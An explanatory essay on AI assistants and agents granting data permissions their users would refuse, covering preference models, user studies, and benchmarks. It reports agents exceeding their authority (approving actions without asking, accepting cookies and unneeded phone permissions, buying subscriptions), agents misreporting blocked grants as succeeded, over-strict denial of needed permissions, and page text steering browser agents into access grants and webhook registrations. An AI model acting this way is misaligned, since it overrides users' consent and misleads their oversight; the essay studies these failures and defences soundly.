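# When an AI assistant grants permissions its user would refuse

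## How an assistant comes to record a yes its user did not mean

An AI assistant is software that acts for a user. The term covers both the voice assistant in a smart speaker and newer agents, in which a large language model picks and uses tools to work in a person's browser, mailbox or calendar. Much of what an assistant can do comes from add-ons. A third-party skill is an add-on made by someone other than the assistant's maker. Many skills request something from the user before they run, such as a location, a list of contacts or access to an account. A permission request is a yes-or-no request to use the user's data or act on the user's accounts. A grant is a yes, along with whatever access it opens.

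Serramia, Criado and Luck (2023), in *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms*, give an everyday case. A user asks an assistant about the weather. Before giving the forecast, the weather skill asks for access to the user's contacts so that it can message them a recommendation for the skill. The user is tired or in a hurry and says yes just to get the forecast, but would have refused on reflection.

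A weather app doesn't need the user's contacts to show a forecast, but it asks for them first, so agreeing looks like the way to get the forecast without delay. The harm comes later, and some of it falls on the people in the contacts list.

The user's true preference is the answer they would give after understanding and considering the request. The recorded preference is what the assistant has stored, or assumes, about that answer. In the weather case the two differ because the user gave an automatic yes, meaning a yes given without considering the request. An assistant can also give an automatic yes. A wrong yes is a grant the user would have refused, and a wrong no is a refusal of something the user would have granted.

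### Permissions at installation and during use

Phones and computers have long handled permission requests in two ways. With install-time permissions, the user sees what access an application requests and decides before it runs. With runtime permissions, the system asks when the application tries to access something, such as the phone's location. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that both methods work less well for agents.

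Install-time permissions work only if someone can list the necessary data in advance, but a list made at installation cannot anticipate what data an agent will use. An agent told to book a flight chooses a travel tool, makes a plan, and finds out along the way that it needs a name, a date of birth and a payment card. A malicious or buggy travel tool may also direct the agent to include a passport number for a domestic flight that does not require one. If a tool's description specifies only relevant user data, the language model has to decide which data that includes.

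Runtime permissions avoid that problem but can prompt the user too often. They suit a phone application because it uses only a few resources and its user is tapping through screens anyway. An agent may need several pieces of data for a single query, and each prompt interrupts someone who delegated the work to avoid attending to it. Wu and colleagues think install-time permission could still serve for connecting an agent to an account through OAuth, the common standard for letting one service access a user's account at another.

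Designers have responded by letting the assistant do some of the answering. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system that has four settings for when an agent lacks a permission. In "Ask", the agent requests it from the user. In "Skip", the agent suggests a way around the forbidden resource or asks the user how to proceed. In "Infer", a language model works out which permissions the agent needs, but they take effect only if the user approves. In "YOLO", the model works them out and grants them without asking the user.

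Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting in which Claude, the company's language model, makes permission decisions on the user's behalf while it writes and runs code. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several subscription plans start in that setting from August 14, 2026, and an October 22 update announces the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. A recorded yes may therefore have come from the user or the assistant, so a description of the error that covers both cases is useful.

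### A model of what the assistant knows

*Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms* (Serramia, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) represents a user's preferences over a finite set of elements, X. An element is usually an action the assistant could take, such as sharing data with a certain company, but it can also include a condition ("share if the user is notified"). The user's preference about each element is a number from −1 (total disapproval) to 1 (total approval), with 0 for neutrality.

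Every user then has two profiles. The real profile, p_u, holds the user's actual preference about every element. The assistant's profile, p_ag, holds what the assistant knows of those preferences, with ○ wherever it knows nothing. This differs from 0, which means that the user does not mind either way.

A completion process, which the paper calls *comp*, takes the assistant's profile and puts a number in place of every ○. The output is a completed profile, p\*. *Comp* can be any procedure that yields numbers. Asking the user is one; the paper's own proposal is to predict the missing value from the answers of similar users. The preference approximation problem is to find the process that makes the distance between the real profile and the completed one as small as possible:

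minimise dis(p_u, p\*)

The definition does not specify a distance function. In their example, Serramia and colleagues use Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences on each element. We can call this number the preference distance.

A device can't act on numbers alone, so a further step turns the completed profile into norms, which here are permissions and prohibitions. Values close to 1 become permissions, and values close to −1 become prohibitions. Other devices and services can check these norms before they ask for data, so an error in the profile can have effects well beyond the conversation where it arose.

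### The example, step by step

The paper's example has three elements: sharing data with the assistant's manufacturer (x₁), with the internet provider (x₂) and with the developers of third-party skills (x₃). The user disapproves of all three, so the real profile is (−1, −1, −1). The assistant has only the first two answers, so its profile is (−1, −1, ○).

The user now opens a third-party skill that requires the missing preference, so the assistant asks for it. The user wants to get on with using the skill and automatically answers yes, although their real preference is no. The completed profile becomes (−1, −1, 1). The real and recorded values agree for the manufacturer and the internet provider, so those differences are 0. For skill developers, the difference is −1 − 1 = −2. The distance between the real and recorded profiles is therefore √(0 + 0 + 4) = 2, the most that one wrong entry can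 produce on a scale from −1 to 1. If the user had answered no, the distance would have been 0.

In this example the assistant acts carefully. It notices that it lacks an answer and asks the user, the only person who has it, but the user mistakenly says yes. Serramia and colleagues include the case to show that asking the user is an imperfect way to fill gaps.

Suppose instead that the assistant answers yes to the skill without asking the user. The completed profile is again (−1, −1, 1) and the distance is again 2, because the formula uses only the real profile and the completed profile, and neither records who answered. But the developer would have to repair the two faults in nearly opposite ways. An assistant that answered without asking should perhaps have asked, but asking more often will not help if the user answers by reflex.

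The example has another consequence, which the paper does not dwell on, because the third element is sharing data with the developers of third-party skills *in general*. A user who says yes to one weather skill has a 1 recorded for all of them, and once that 1 becomes a permission, the next skill can have the data without the user being asked. The entry is also no longer blank, so it no longer prompts the assistant to ask. Some later check would have to reopen it. In the paper with the weather case, Serramia and colleagues suggest that the assistant predict the preference again from time to time, and go back to the user if the new prediction disagrees with the entry and is not reliable enough to act on.

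All of this assumes one user per device, as Serramia and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusions. On a speaker in a family kitchen, one person's hurried yes may give access to another person's data, and it is not obvious whose profile should count as the real one. In *Multi-user Norm Consensus*, Serramia, Criado and Luck (2024) study agents shared by several people and look for a small set of norms that covers as many of the users' preferences as possible.

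### Routes to a wrong yes

Of the ways this happens, reflexive approval by the user has the most data behind it. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The contrast is better evidence of reflex than the 97% alone, because most permission prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that deserve a yes. Anthropic also had a research vendor run a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the vendor replaced one ordinary prompt with a request to run a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

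This evidence is a little weaker because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, the commands concerned code rather than personal data, and the figures come from a company explaining why it had replaced the prompts with an automated check. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% over a session is what we would expect if repetition wears down attention. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a paper on permission dialogs for agents that call outside tools, describes the same fatigue as a cause of reflexive clicks on "Allow".

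Some wrong answers come from misunderstanding rather than haste. Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people for an online study in which they trained an imaginary future assistant. Participants picked the data they thought a query needed and decided what the assistant could share. In a quarter of the permission questions, the researchers added data that the query did not need. Participants granted too much considerably more often than too little. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary, and 37.5% of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary. They did so even though every permission question warned that the agent or its tools might collect data they did not need.

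It is hard to tell how many of those grants were wrong yeses, because the researchers scored answers against what the task required rather than what participants wanted. Someone may be content to let a chat tool have a workspace name it doesn't need. But the participants who mistook unnecessary data for necessary data did not understand the question they were answering, and a person's true preference is the answer they would give if they understood it.

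An assistant can record a wrong yes without any click from the user, by guessing that the user has given permission. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", Claude once approved creating an email draft on its own, and the browser's log showed that the request was tagged as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their prompt.

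The user had picked a setting whose name implies that the assistant will ask first, but it didn't ask, and the user could not stop it from guessing without blocking the tool. That should worry builders, even though an email draft is a small matter and the guess may have been right, since the researchers had asked for something. A language model's account of its own reasons is also weak evidence of how the product works inside. In ChatGPT's agent mode, where the model operates a remote browser, Michael and Roesner could not set any permissions for the browser, and the agent went into Gmail without the approval that ordinary chat mode required.

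Some systems are also designed to guess. Five of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed take no permission settings from the user and instead predict the policy from context, such as the wording of the query. The automated check in Claude Code is similar, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study, far more than people did. But whether an action is dangerous is a different question from whether the user would allow it. Anthropic describes the check as aimed at actions that are irreversible, destructive or reach outside the user's environment. It also has rules about where sensitive information can go. Such a check might well stop the weather skill from taking the contacts, but it could also allow many harmless requests that this particular user would have refused.

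An assistant can also apply an earlier approval to something the user never considered. Michael and Roesner found that in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, a new session started without the permissions of previous ones, but an old session kept all of its grants if the user went back to it, and the app offered no way to withdraw them. Two of the research proposals they reviewed update the user's policy from single decisions to allow or deny, with no means of preventing or reversing the update, and so treat one answer as valid in every later circumstance. *Options, Not Clicks* points out that "Always Allow" grants lasting authority when the user may only have meant to get past the action on the screen. In the worked example, the yes to x₃ likewise began as an answer about one skill and became a rule for all of them.

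Finally, a page the assistant reads, or the task itself, can push it towards a yes. In the tests in *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026), some pages contained instructions to complete access grants or registrations that the user's task had never mentioned. Browser agents without a defence complied in all 73 of their runs with such pages. The task can create the same pressure without an attacker. If an agent is sent to fetch the forecast and the request for contacts stands in the way, yes is the quickest way to finish, as it was for the hurried user. *OverAct* (2026) studies agents that do more with their tools than the user asked. Its baseline instruction is only to use the tools to help the user. The alternatives it tests include an instruction to take no extra actions, "even if they might be helpful", and another to ask a clarifying question rather than guess when it is unclear which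 tools the user meant.

One of these routes can lead to another. A yes given by reflex on Monday can be recorded as a preference that an assistant relies on in good faith on Friday, and by then nobody may be able to tell where the yes came from.

### Where the distance falls short

The preference distance is useful because it measures how large an error a wrong yes is, whoever produced it. But it has serious gaps as a target for an assistant to minimise. These are easiest to see by varying the third entry of the example while keeping the other two correct.

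| Real preference on x₃ | Recorded value | What happened | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | Wrong yes | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | Wrong no | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | The record treats the user as neutral | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | Correct refusal | 0 |
| −1 | ○ | The gap stays open | No value |

Any distance between a user's real profile and the record gives a wrong yes and a wrong no on the same element the same score, because distances are symmetric by definition. If the real profile is (−1, −1, −1) and the record is (−1, −1, 1), the error is a wrong yes. If the two are swapped, the error is a wrong no, but the distance is the same. A designer could make some elements count for more, say by multiplying the squared difference on bank details by ten, and the result would still be a distance, but a needless refusal to share bank details would then also weigh ten times as much. If one error is worse for the user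 than the other, as is often the case, something other than a distance has to account for the difference.

The distance also does not depend on whether anyone can undo the harm. It compares two profiles at one moment and leaves out what the assistant did based on the record before it was corrected. Suppose the user of the weather skill discovers the mistake the next morning and corrects the record to −1. The distance drops from 2 to 0, but the developer already has the contacts, and the messages recommending the skill have gone out. A wrong no in the same place would usually have left things as they were, and the user could have reversed it with one tap.

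As the bottom row of the table shows, the model has no score for an assistant that leaves the question open until its user can answer, because *comp* must fill every gap in the profile with a number. Writing 0 does not solve this. It records the user as indifferent, which is false in the example, and gives a distance of 1, halfway between the distances for a correct refusal and a wrong yes.

Serramia and colleagues do allow for uncertainty at the later step. In one of their examples the thresholds are −0.25 and 0.25, and a predicted value between them produces neither a permission nor a prohibition, so the system falls back on other means such as asking for consent. This is sensible, and it makes their method as a whole more cautious than their definition of the problem. But the definition says to minimise preference distance, which doesn't measure this caution, so an assistant judged on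 that distance alone gets no credit for leaving a case undecided.

The real profile has no gaps. This assumes that the user already holds a definite view on every element, including ones that have never come up, and that a single number can express it. That assumption would not have fitted many of the people in Wu and colleagues' study. They could choose between always sharing, sharing now but answering again next time, refusing now but answering again next time, and never sharing. For data that the task needed, they chose "always" in 33.8% of cases and "never" in 10.7%, so more than half of their answers applied only to the present occasion. Since elements may include conditions, the model could handle such answers by splitting each element into one per occasion, but this would create many more gaps, each of which would need a number.

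Finally, nobody can compute the distance for a live user, because the assistant does not have the user's real profile. In their tests, Serramia and colleagues treat the answers to an existing survey on data sharing as true preferences. They hide some of each person's answers and measure how close the predictions come to them. Participants in that survey answered 170 questions on average. This is a weakness, because the paper starts from the observation that people who face constant questions stop giving true answers.

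## Recognising a permission request that the task does not cover

An assistant can't look up its user's real profile, but it can compare a permission request with the task the user gave it, which doesn't require predicting anything about the user. If someone asks for a forecast without mentioning contacts, the assistant needs some basis other than the task for answering a request for contacts. It can make this comparison only if it notices that a permission request differs from the other things it clicks while getting the forecast.

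### Why a request looks like an obstacle

A browser agent works in a loop. Software sends the current page to a language model, the model picks an action such as clicking a button or entering text, and the software carries out the action and returns the resulting page. The user gives the instruction once, at the start. When a permission dialog appears, the model receives it as another page with buttons. If clicking "Allow" removes the dialog and brings back the content, the click moves the agent closer to finishing, and the task contains no reason not to click.

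*"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps, points out that existing benchmarks check whether an agent reaches the right final state and treat permission dialogs as obstacles. An agent would lose no points on such a benchmark for granting every request.

An agent can often continue its task just as well by refusing a permission request as by granting it. Its choice in these cases is therefore a fair test of whether it treats the request as a decision about its user's data.

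### Cookie banners

Cookie banners suit this test because the task rarely requires accepting them. *Can the GPC standard eliminate consent banners in the EU?* (2025) explains that under EU law, a website needs no consent for a cookie that is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested, such as a shopping cart. If the site follows the law, it is asking for consent to cookies that the requested service doesn't need.

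Accepting cookies also measurably increases tracking. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) counted the requests that websites sent to trackers. Sites with a cookie notice averaged 43.4 requests before the visitor made any choice, 218.5 after the visitor accepted and 44.5 after the visitor rejected. Rejecting avoids most of the increase, although 62% of the sites that accepted a rejection still sent more tracker requests than before.

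In *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) tested three models of that period on a working copy of an Austrian news site. Each agent had to summarise the headline article and encountered one of three banners: a footer it could ignore, a dialog that blocked the page until the agent made a choice, or an openly manipulative dialog that used false urgency and claimed that nearly everybody accepts. Every banner had an "Accept All" button, but "Deny All" was on a separate settings screen, at least one more click away. Each model had ten trials with each banner.

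| Banner | GPT-4o accepted | Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted | Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footer the agent could ignore | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dialog that blocked the page | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Openly manipulative dialog | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-4o behaved as the obstacle explanation predicts. It left the footer alone and mostly accepted when the banner blocked its way, although in two of those eight trials it tried other routes first. Claude and Gemini are harder to explain because they accepted the footer every time, even though it did not block them. They seem to accept more out of habit than to get past an obstacle.

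No model opened the detailed settings of any banner. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites a study in which only 0.4% of human visitors did. The only "Deny All" button was in those settings, so agents that didn't accept probably didn't register a refusal either. They seem to have read the article and left the banner unanswered.

All three models turned down the manipulative dialog, which is good news but doesn't tell us much about ordinary browsing. Nitu and colleagues deliberately made the dialog's deceptive intent what they call somewhat obvious. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) reports that real manipulative designs have become subtler and legally more ambiguous under pressure from regulators, with opt-outs that do nothing and sites that charge for opting out. The models said yes to the two banners without lurid wording in 48 of 60 trials.

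Later in 2025, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues removed the extra click in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*. They sent eight commercial agents to find the cheapest shoes on test pages whose cookie banner had one button to accept all and another to deny all. One version of the page left the prices visible, one covered them with the banner, and one withheld them until the agent accepted or rejected the cookies.

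Four of the eight agents accepted all cookies in at least one version of the page. Claude Computer Use, ChatGPT Agent and the Chrome version of Browser Use, an open-source agent, did so only when the page withheld its content. Rejecting the cookies would have revealed the prices just as quickly, so these agents did not need to accept them to finish the task. Amazon's Nova Act also accepted when the banner only covered the page. Claude for Chrome and an agent called Director both rejected the cookies when the page forced a choice, which shows that this behaviour is avoidable. Google's Project Mariner involved its user, though the paper is inconsistent about whether the agent asked how to proceed or announced that it would accept.

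Some permissions were granted by a browser extension or a fixed setting rather than by a model. The Chromium version of Browser Use accepted cookies on all three pages because it came with an extension that gets rid of cookie notices by accepting them. Browser Use also had a fixed setting that granted every website's request to send notifications, while ChatGPT Agent and Director automatically denied the same request. Only three of the eight products let the agent interact with the browser's own permission prompts. Improving the model's judgement will not change these automatic answers, so builders also need to check extensions and browser defaults.

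### Phone permission dialogs

A newer and better controlled study, *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently*, placed imitation Android permission dialogs in the middle of ordinary tasks in five phone apps. The requests ranged from permissions the task needed to sensitive permissions irrelevant to it. During a task to set a morning alarm, for example, the clock app might request permission to send notifications, without which the alarm would not go off, or to use the microphone, so that the user could stop alarms by voice. The agents' instructions did not mention permissions. The paper ran 1,072 trials across four models.

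GPT-5 granted 25.6% of the permission requests that the task did not need, Doubao 26.8%, Qwen 56.1% and Gemini 69.2%. There was no attacker, and all the dialogs looked ordinary and were plainly worded.

The researchers then varied one thing at a time. In one experiment the agent was working in the calendar, and two dialogs differed only in the app that made the request. The four models granted the request in 26 of 32 trials when it came from the calendar and in none when it came from a music app. During a music task, they granted the calendar's request slightly less often than the music app's, so a general trust in system apps does not explain the difference.

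Another experiment kept the dialog the same and changed the task. In the dialog, a calendar requested the user's contacts in order to share playlists, which is an odd purpose for a calendar. The models granted the request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task and in 43 of 56 during a calendar task.

The models seem to have checked whether the requesting app belonged to the task, but gave much less weight to what it requested. Checking the app is sensible and stopped the music app completely, but it doesn't help with the weather skill, which the user opened on purpose. That skill passes the check even though its request for contacts is unrelated to the forecast.

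In several reasoning traces from the calendar trials, Gemini wrote that the link between the event and the contacts was unclear, then chose "Allow" to continue. In another, it identified the "Don't allow" button and still picked "Allow". The researchers rightly decline to treat these traces as a record of what happens inside the model. They base their case on the counts, which agree with the traces.

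Instructions reduced unneeded grants, but they also reduced needed ones. When the prompt told the agent to consider whether its current task required the permission, Gemini's unneeded grants fell from 69.2% to 22.7%, while its needed grants only fell from 100% to 94%. For GPT-5, unneeded grants fell from 25.6% to 2.6%, but needed grants fell from 67.6% to 34.9%. A stricter prompt, which told the agent to deny anything not strictly necessary, almost eliminated unneeded grants for all four models but cut needed grants to between 16% and 53%. Under that prompt, Gemini allowed the clock's notifications in only a third of trials, which is a serious error when it means an alarm never sounds.

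### Interfaces designed to get a yes

A dark pattern is a design that distorts a person's decision, for example by hiding the option to refuse. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested agents in 88 scenarios, each with one dark pattern. The dark patterns worked on the two most susceptible agents, Skyvern and Browser Use, 72.3% and 69.3% of the time. These agents also had some of the highest task completion rates. This is consistent with the idea that prioritising task completion contributes to the problem, but other differences between the agents could also explain the result.

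The most effective category was obstruction, which makes the choice that the designer dislikes slow or hard to reach. A banner with "Accept All" in front and "Deny All" behind a settings screen is a mild case. Obstruction worked in 52.2% of cases across all agents. *DECEPTICON* (2025) also ranks obstruction first, with much higher averages of 89% and 97% for two kinds of agent. Leading agents completed over 99% of the same tasks when the researchers removed the dark patterns, so the tasks were not too hard. The rates in the two benchmarks probably differ because they use different agents and scenarios.

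Agents can do better at detecting manipulation when that is their task. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, built an agent to audit 456 data brokers' websites, where people can request the data held on them. Its best version detected several kinds of obstruction well when compared with human annotations of 100 sites. It was weaker on designs that depend on visual prominence, and the researchers still recommend human oversight. A model may therefore be able to recognise an obstructive design and still click through it while doing another task.

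Permission requests can instead go to a separate checker whose only job is to judge them. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* reports a small trial of this on eight calendar tasks. The checker granted none of the unneeded requests but only 4 of the 32 needed ones, while agents without it had granted 30. Its instructions were to deny anything merely useful or uncertain, which explains much of the result. A cautious checker that can only allow or deny has to refuse doubtful requests.

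Few evaluations yet test how well agents manage these settings. Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found no existing framework that did so when they built *WebSP-Eval*, a benchmark of website security and privacy tasks such as managing cookie preferences.

### Delegating the work without choosing the recipient

The unneeded requests so far have been fairly easy to tell apart from the task, but they are harder to recognise when they involve exactly the kind of work the user delegated.

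Hossen gives a case from billing software in which a user tells an agent to complete any pending setup tasks in an integration guide. One such task might be to register a webhook, an address where a service sends an account's events from then on. This is setup work, so the user did ask for this kind of action, but the user never said where the account's billing events should go. If the agent copies the address from a page, the page's author has chosen who receives them.

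Purchases raise the same problem. Nitu and colleagues asked their agents to find a sweepstake on the news site and enter it, which required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet subscribed in all ten trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in seven. The same models did not subscribe to read a paywalled article, and used its headline or free articles instead. They avoided paying when they could work around the paywall, but usually paid when the task required it. The researchers had supplied made-up card details for use if needed, which could be read as permission to pay. But the user had asked to enter a contest, and had not chosen a newspaper subscription or any of its three price tiers.

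In computer security, an agent in this position is called a confused deputy. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Hardy, on which Hossen draws. Hardy's example is a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a billing file. Users could choose where the compiler saved its output, so a user who entered the billing file's name could make the compiler overwrite it. The compiler's permission came from one party and the file name from another, and the compiler never checked whether the permission applied to that user's request.

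A browser agent combines its inputs in the same way. It acts with the authority of the user's signed-in session and takes the account, recipient or address from a page. Ordinary web defences do not catch this. A service can stop another website from forging a request by checking that the request came through the service's own form, but the agent's request passes that check because the agent submits that form.

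### Testing whether agents compare the request with the task

In June 2026, Hossen tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 on access grants and webhook registrations. Text on a page could lead both models to make grants the task never named. Adding a written policy to Claude Haiku 4.5's prompt that only the task could authorise a grant prevented just 3 of 10 such grants.

In 92 control runs with the same tasks but harmless pages without such text, no agent sent a grant or registration request. A protective check at the service was active in most of those runs, but it acts only on requests that arrive, so it can't explain why none were sent. The result is weaker than it looks because the harmless version of the access-grant test had no link to the consent page. The 20 webhook runs kept the link to the settings page, so they are better evidence that agents don't go looking for things to authorise.

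In another control, closer to everyday use, the task authorised a named application to access an account called Billing Workspace Archive, but the page and its consent screen requested access to Billing Workspace. Everything else matched, and the page contained no attack. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an approval for the page's account in 5 of 5 runs. GPT-5.5 did so in none of 8 runs, and explained in its closing reports that the account on the screen was not the one in the task. The runs were few, but they show that a current model can fail to compare two account names it can see, and that another model can compare them correctly.

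### A list the page cannot change

Hossen's remedy has the service, rather than the model, compare each request with the task. Before the agent starts, the service receives a list of what the task authorises. For an access grant, an entry names the account and the application that will receive access. For a webhook, it gives the exact address. A task that only calls for a summary has an empty list. The service completes a request only if it matches an entry. Since the list exists before the agent opens any page, nothing on a page can add to it.

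With this check in place, the service rejected the requests in all 70 runs with steering text and in all 5 runs where Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the wrong account. It allowed the action in all 73 runs where the task had named it. A list with only the application's name would have let the wrong account through. The tested design still had a gap, because the service compared the scope with its own record of the pending request and not with the task. Hossen notes that a real deployment would also have to put the scope on the list.

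The check can inconvenience users. "Complete any pending setup tasks" produces an empty list, so the service would also reject a legitimate address until the user repeats the instruction with the address in it. The check also does not correct the agent's report. After the service had blocked an access grant, the agent still recommended the approval as a next step in its closing report in 49 of 53 runs, and in two others it claimed that the access had gone through. A user who trusts the assistant might then approve the request by reflex, so the service should show the user its decision directly, not through the agent's summary.

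The experiment is far from a working product. Hossen ran every website in a testbed, with no login or second confirmation. The consent page had only an approve button, so an agent could refuse only by leaving. A visible "Deny" button might have changed the figures. The program that drew up the list from the user's instruction recognised two fixed forms of wording. A program that handled free text would sometimes block something the user wanted or allow something they did not. Outside services would also need a way to identify sessions controlled by an agent, and to receive the list through a channel that web pages can't write to.

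A builder who doesn't control the service can still apply part of the idea. For a webhook, the agent's browser can compare the outgoing address with the task, because the request contains everything that needs checking. An access grant is harder to check, because some of its details may exist only in the service's record.

### Comparing a request with the task

The comparison is the same whoever makes it. It works best if the assistant, or software around it, records what the task authorises before opening any page and then applies these steps to each request.

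1. Name the recipient: who will get the data or the access. This includes the company behind a skill or an application, and any address to which a service will send data.
2. Name the data or the account, as exactly as the request allows. "Billing Workspace" and "Billing Workspace Archive" are different accounts.
3. Name the scope, meaning what the recipient will be able to do. Reading contacts is one thing and messaging them is another.
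4. Name the duration. A grant may last for one use, for the session, or until somebody withdraws it, and access grants and webhooks normally outlast the task that led to them.
5. Compare each of the four with the task. If any of them differs, or the task leaves it open, treat the request as unanswered.

For the weather skill, the comparison looks like this.

| | What the task covers | What the skill requests |
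|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The weather skill, which the user opened | The weather skill and its developer |
| Data | At most a location | The user's contacts |
| Scope | Showing a forecast | Reading the contacts and messaging them |
| Duration | This forecast | Not stated |

Only the recipient matches. An assistant that checked nothing else, as the models in the calendar experiments largely did, would give the skill access to the contacts.

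A task can authorise a permission without mentioning it. Somebody who asks for an alarm every weekday has authorised the clock to send notifications, since the alarm is useless without them. The outcome the user asked for must depend on the permission, not just the next click, but even that is not enough. The sweepstake did require a subscription, but the user had not agreed to buy one. An earlier yes to a similar request covers a new one only if the user meant it to last.

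Some cases will stay unclear. Three experts who judged the phone dialogs agreed in 95.8% of pairings on whether the agent should allow a request, but in only 75% on how necessary it was. One request they disagreed on was access to the phone function for a user who only wanted to look up a contact. An assistant should not decide a case like that by guessing whether its user would allow the request.

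When the assistant leaves a request unanswered, it neither grants the permission nor records a refusal, so the entry in the user's profile stays blank. Many people would let a calendar suggest guests from their contacts, but the assistant cannot tell from the task of adding one event whether its user is one of them.

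## Deciding which requests an assistant may answer for its user

Suppose a new running app requests a user's location. The user has granted location access to every fitness app they have ever installed, and the assistant correctly predicts that they would grant it again. The assistant grants the access, although the user has never told it to answer such requests.

The user could fairly complain about this grant, even though nothing has gone wrong by the definitions used so far (it is not a wrong yes, and the preference distance is 0). Someone could similarly complain about a neighbour who took their ladder without asking, even if they would gladly have lent it. The assistant knew what the user would say but had no authority to say it for them. The user had never heard of the app, so they had not consented to anything.

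Now suppose the user had told the assistant to handle location requests from fitness apps. The assistant then has the authority to answer, but it may still give an answer the user would not have given. If the app sells its users' routes to advertisers, and the user would have refused on learning this, the assistant was authorized to answer but was wrong to say yes. Whether the user has consented to the app's use of the data is a separate question, because they made the arrangement with their assistant before the app came up and may know nothing about the app.

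### What consent adds to a correct guess

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) describes consent as both a mental act, in which a person makes a choice, and a communication that gives the recipient a new power, such as the power to use the person's data without wronging them. Singh finds that neither is enough alone, because a purely mental account can't explain how a private choice gives anyone else a power, and a purely communicative account has trouble with mistakes, such as a yes from a person who misread the question.

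When an assistant predicts what its user would choose, the user has still not made a choice or communicated one. In the case of the running app, the assistant only had evidence of the choice the user would have made.

The hurried user of the weather skill did communicate a yes, so the fault is in the mental part of consent. Singh's criteria for valid consent include that the person acts freely, has true and complete beliefs about the matter, and pays attention. The recipient must not mislead them or have power over them. The user's yes to the weather skill fails the attention criterion, and the timing of the request arguably makes it misleading too.

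Singh also uses a distinction between wrongdoing and culpability. A person does wrong by causing harm without the real consent of someone whose consent they needed. They are culpable if they act without believing they have that consent. If an assistant sends a yes based on a guess, the app's developer has no reason to doubt it. The developer may then wrong the user by using the data without real consent, but not be culpable. The blame would instead fall on whoever built the assistant to send that yes.

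### The case for letting the assistant answer

People often delegate decisions, and their delegations are valid. Someone who signs a power of attorney exercises their will, even though another person will make the later choices. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that a user who delegates to a software agent likewise exercises her autonomy by transferring her authority, so services should start from a strong presumption in favour of admitting the agent. Unlike a prediction, a delegation is chosen and communicated by the user.

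Leaving every decision to the user also has problems. Freiberger (2026), in *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, points out that users can't read every privacy policy and that manipulative dialogs train them to accept. He proposes an agent that settles routine consent choices from a profile of the user and refers uncertain or risky ones to them. The user can review its reasons and override it. If even the minimum consent on a site carries unacceptable risks, the agent warns the user and suggests another site. Users would then keep their attention for the hard choices. The design hasn't been trialled, but it answers the objection that an assistant which decides anything takes control away from its user, because a person who clicks "Allow" fifty times a day doesn't have much control either.

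The argument only covers users who have delegated, though. *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (Seymour, Coté and Such, 2023) cites research in which about half of users wanted to make consent decisions themselves even when they could have handed them to a third party. A builder therefore can't assume that a user who installs an assistant has given it permission to answer for them.

Delegations also have limits. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, describe an agent that tries to book a table and gives the user's address to the first restaurant it contacts. The booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first still has the address. The user authorised a booking, and it is at least doubtful that this covered leaving their address with every restaurant that turned them down. The agent could have asked whether a table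 was free before giving out the address.

A user can authorise an assistant to act without the assistant's agreement, but lawyers may object that software cannot be an agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes the American legal definition, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. The agent must act only for the other person's benefit. Software doesn't agree to anything, so nobody in the arrangement has promised to be loyal to the user.

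Delegation can give an assistant the right to answer for its user. Predicting what the user would say can help the assistant choose an answer, but even a better prediction doesn't give it the right to answer if the user hasn't delegated the decision. Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades.

### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

When a patient cannot make decisions, doctors in the United States usually turn to a surrogate, either a relative or someone the patient named in advance. The surrogate is supposed to make the choice the patient would have made. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, covered 16 studies in which patients answered questions about hypothetical treatments and their surrogates predicted the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better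 than others, and earlier conversations about treatment did not help.

Later research mostly agrees, except on the value of conversation. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%. Two of the older studies it lists found that surrogates made better predictions when they had discussed the patient's wishes or heard the patient discuss them. *I Wish I Knew*, which examines what older adults know about their partners' wishes, reviews evidence that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say that they don't know. An assistant with a long record of its user's habits could likewise have fewer gaps in its record but give no better answers.

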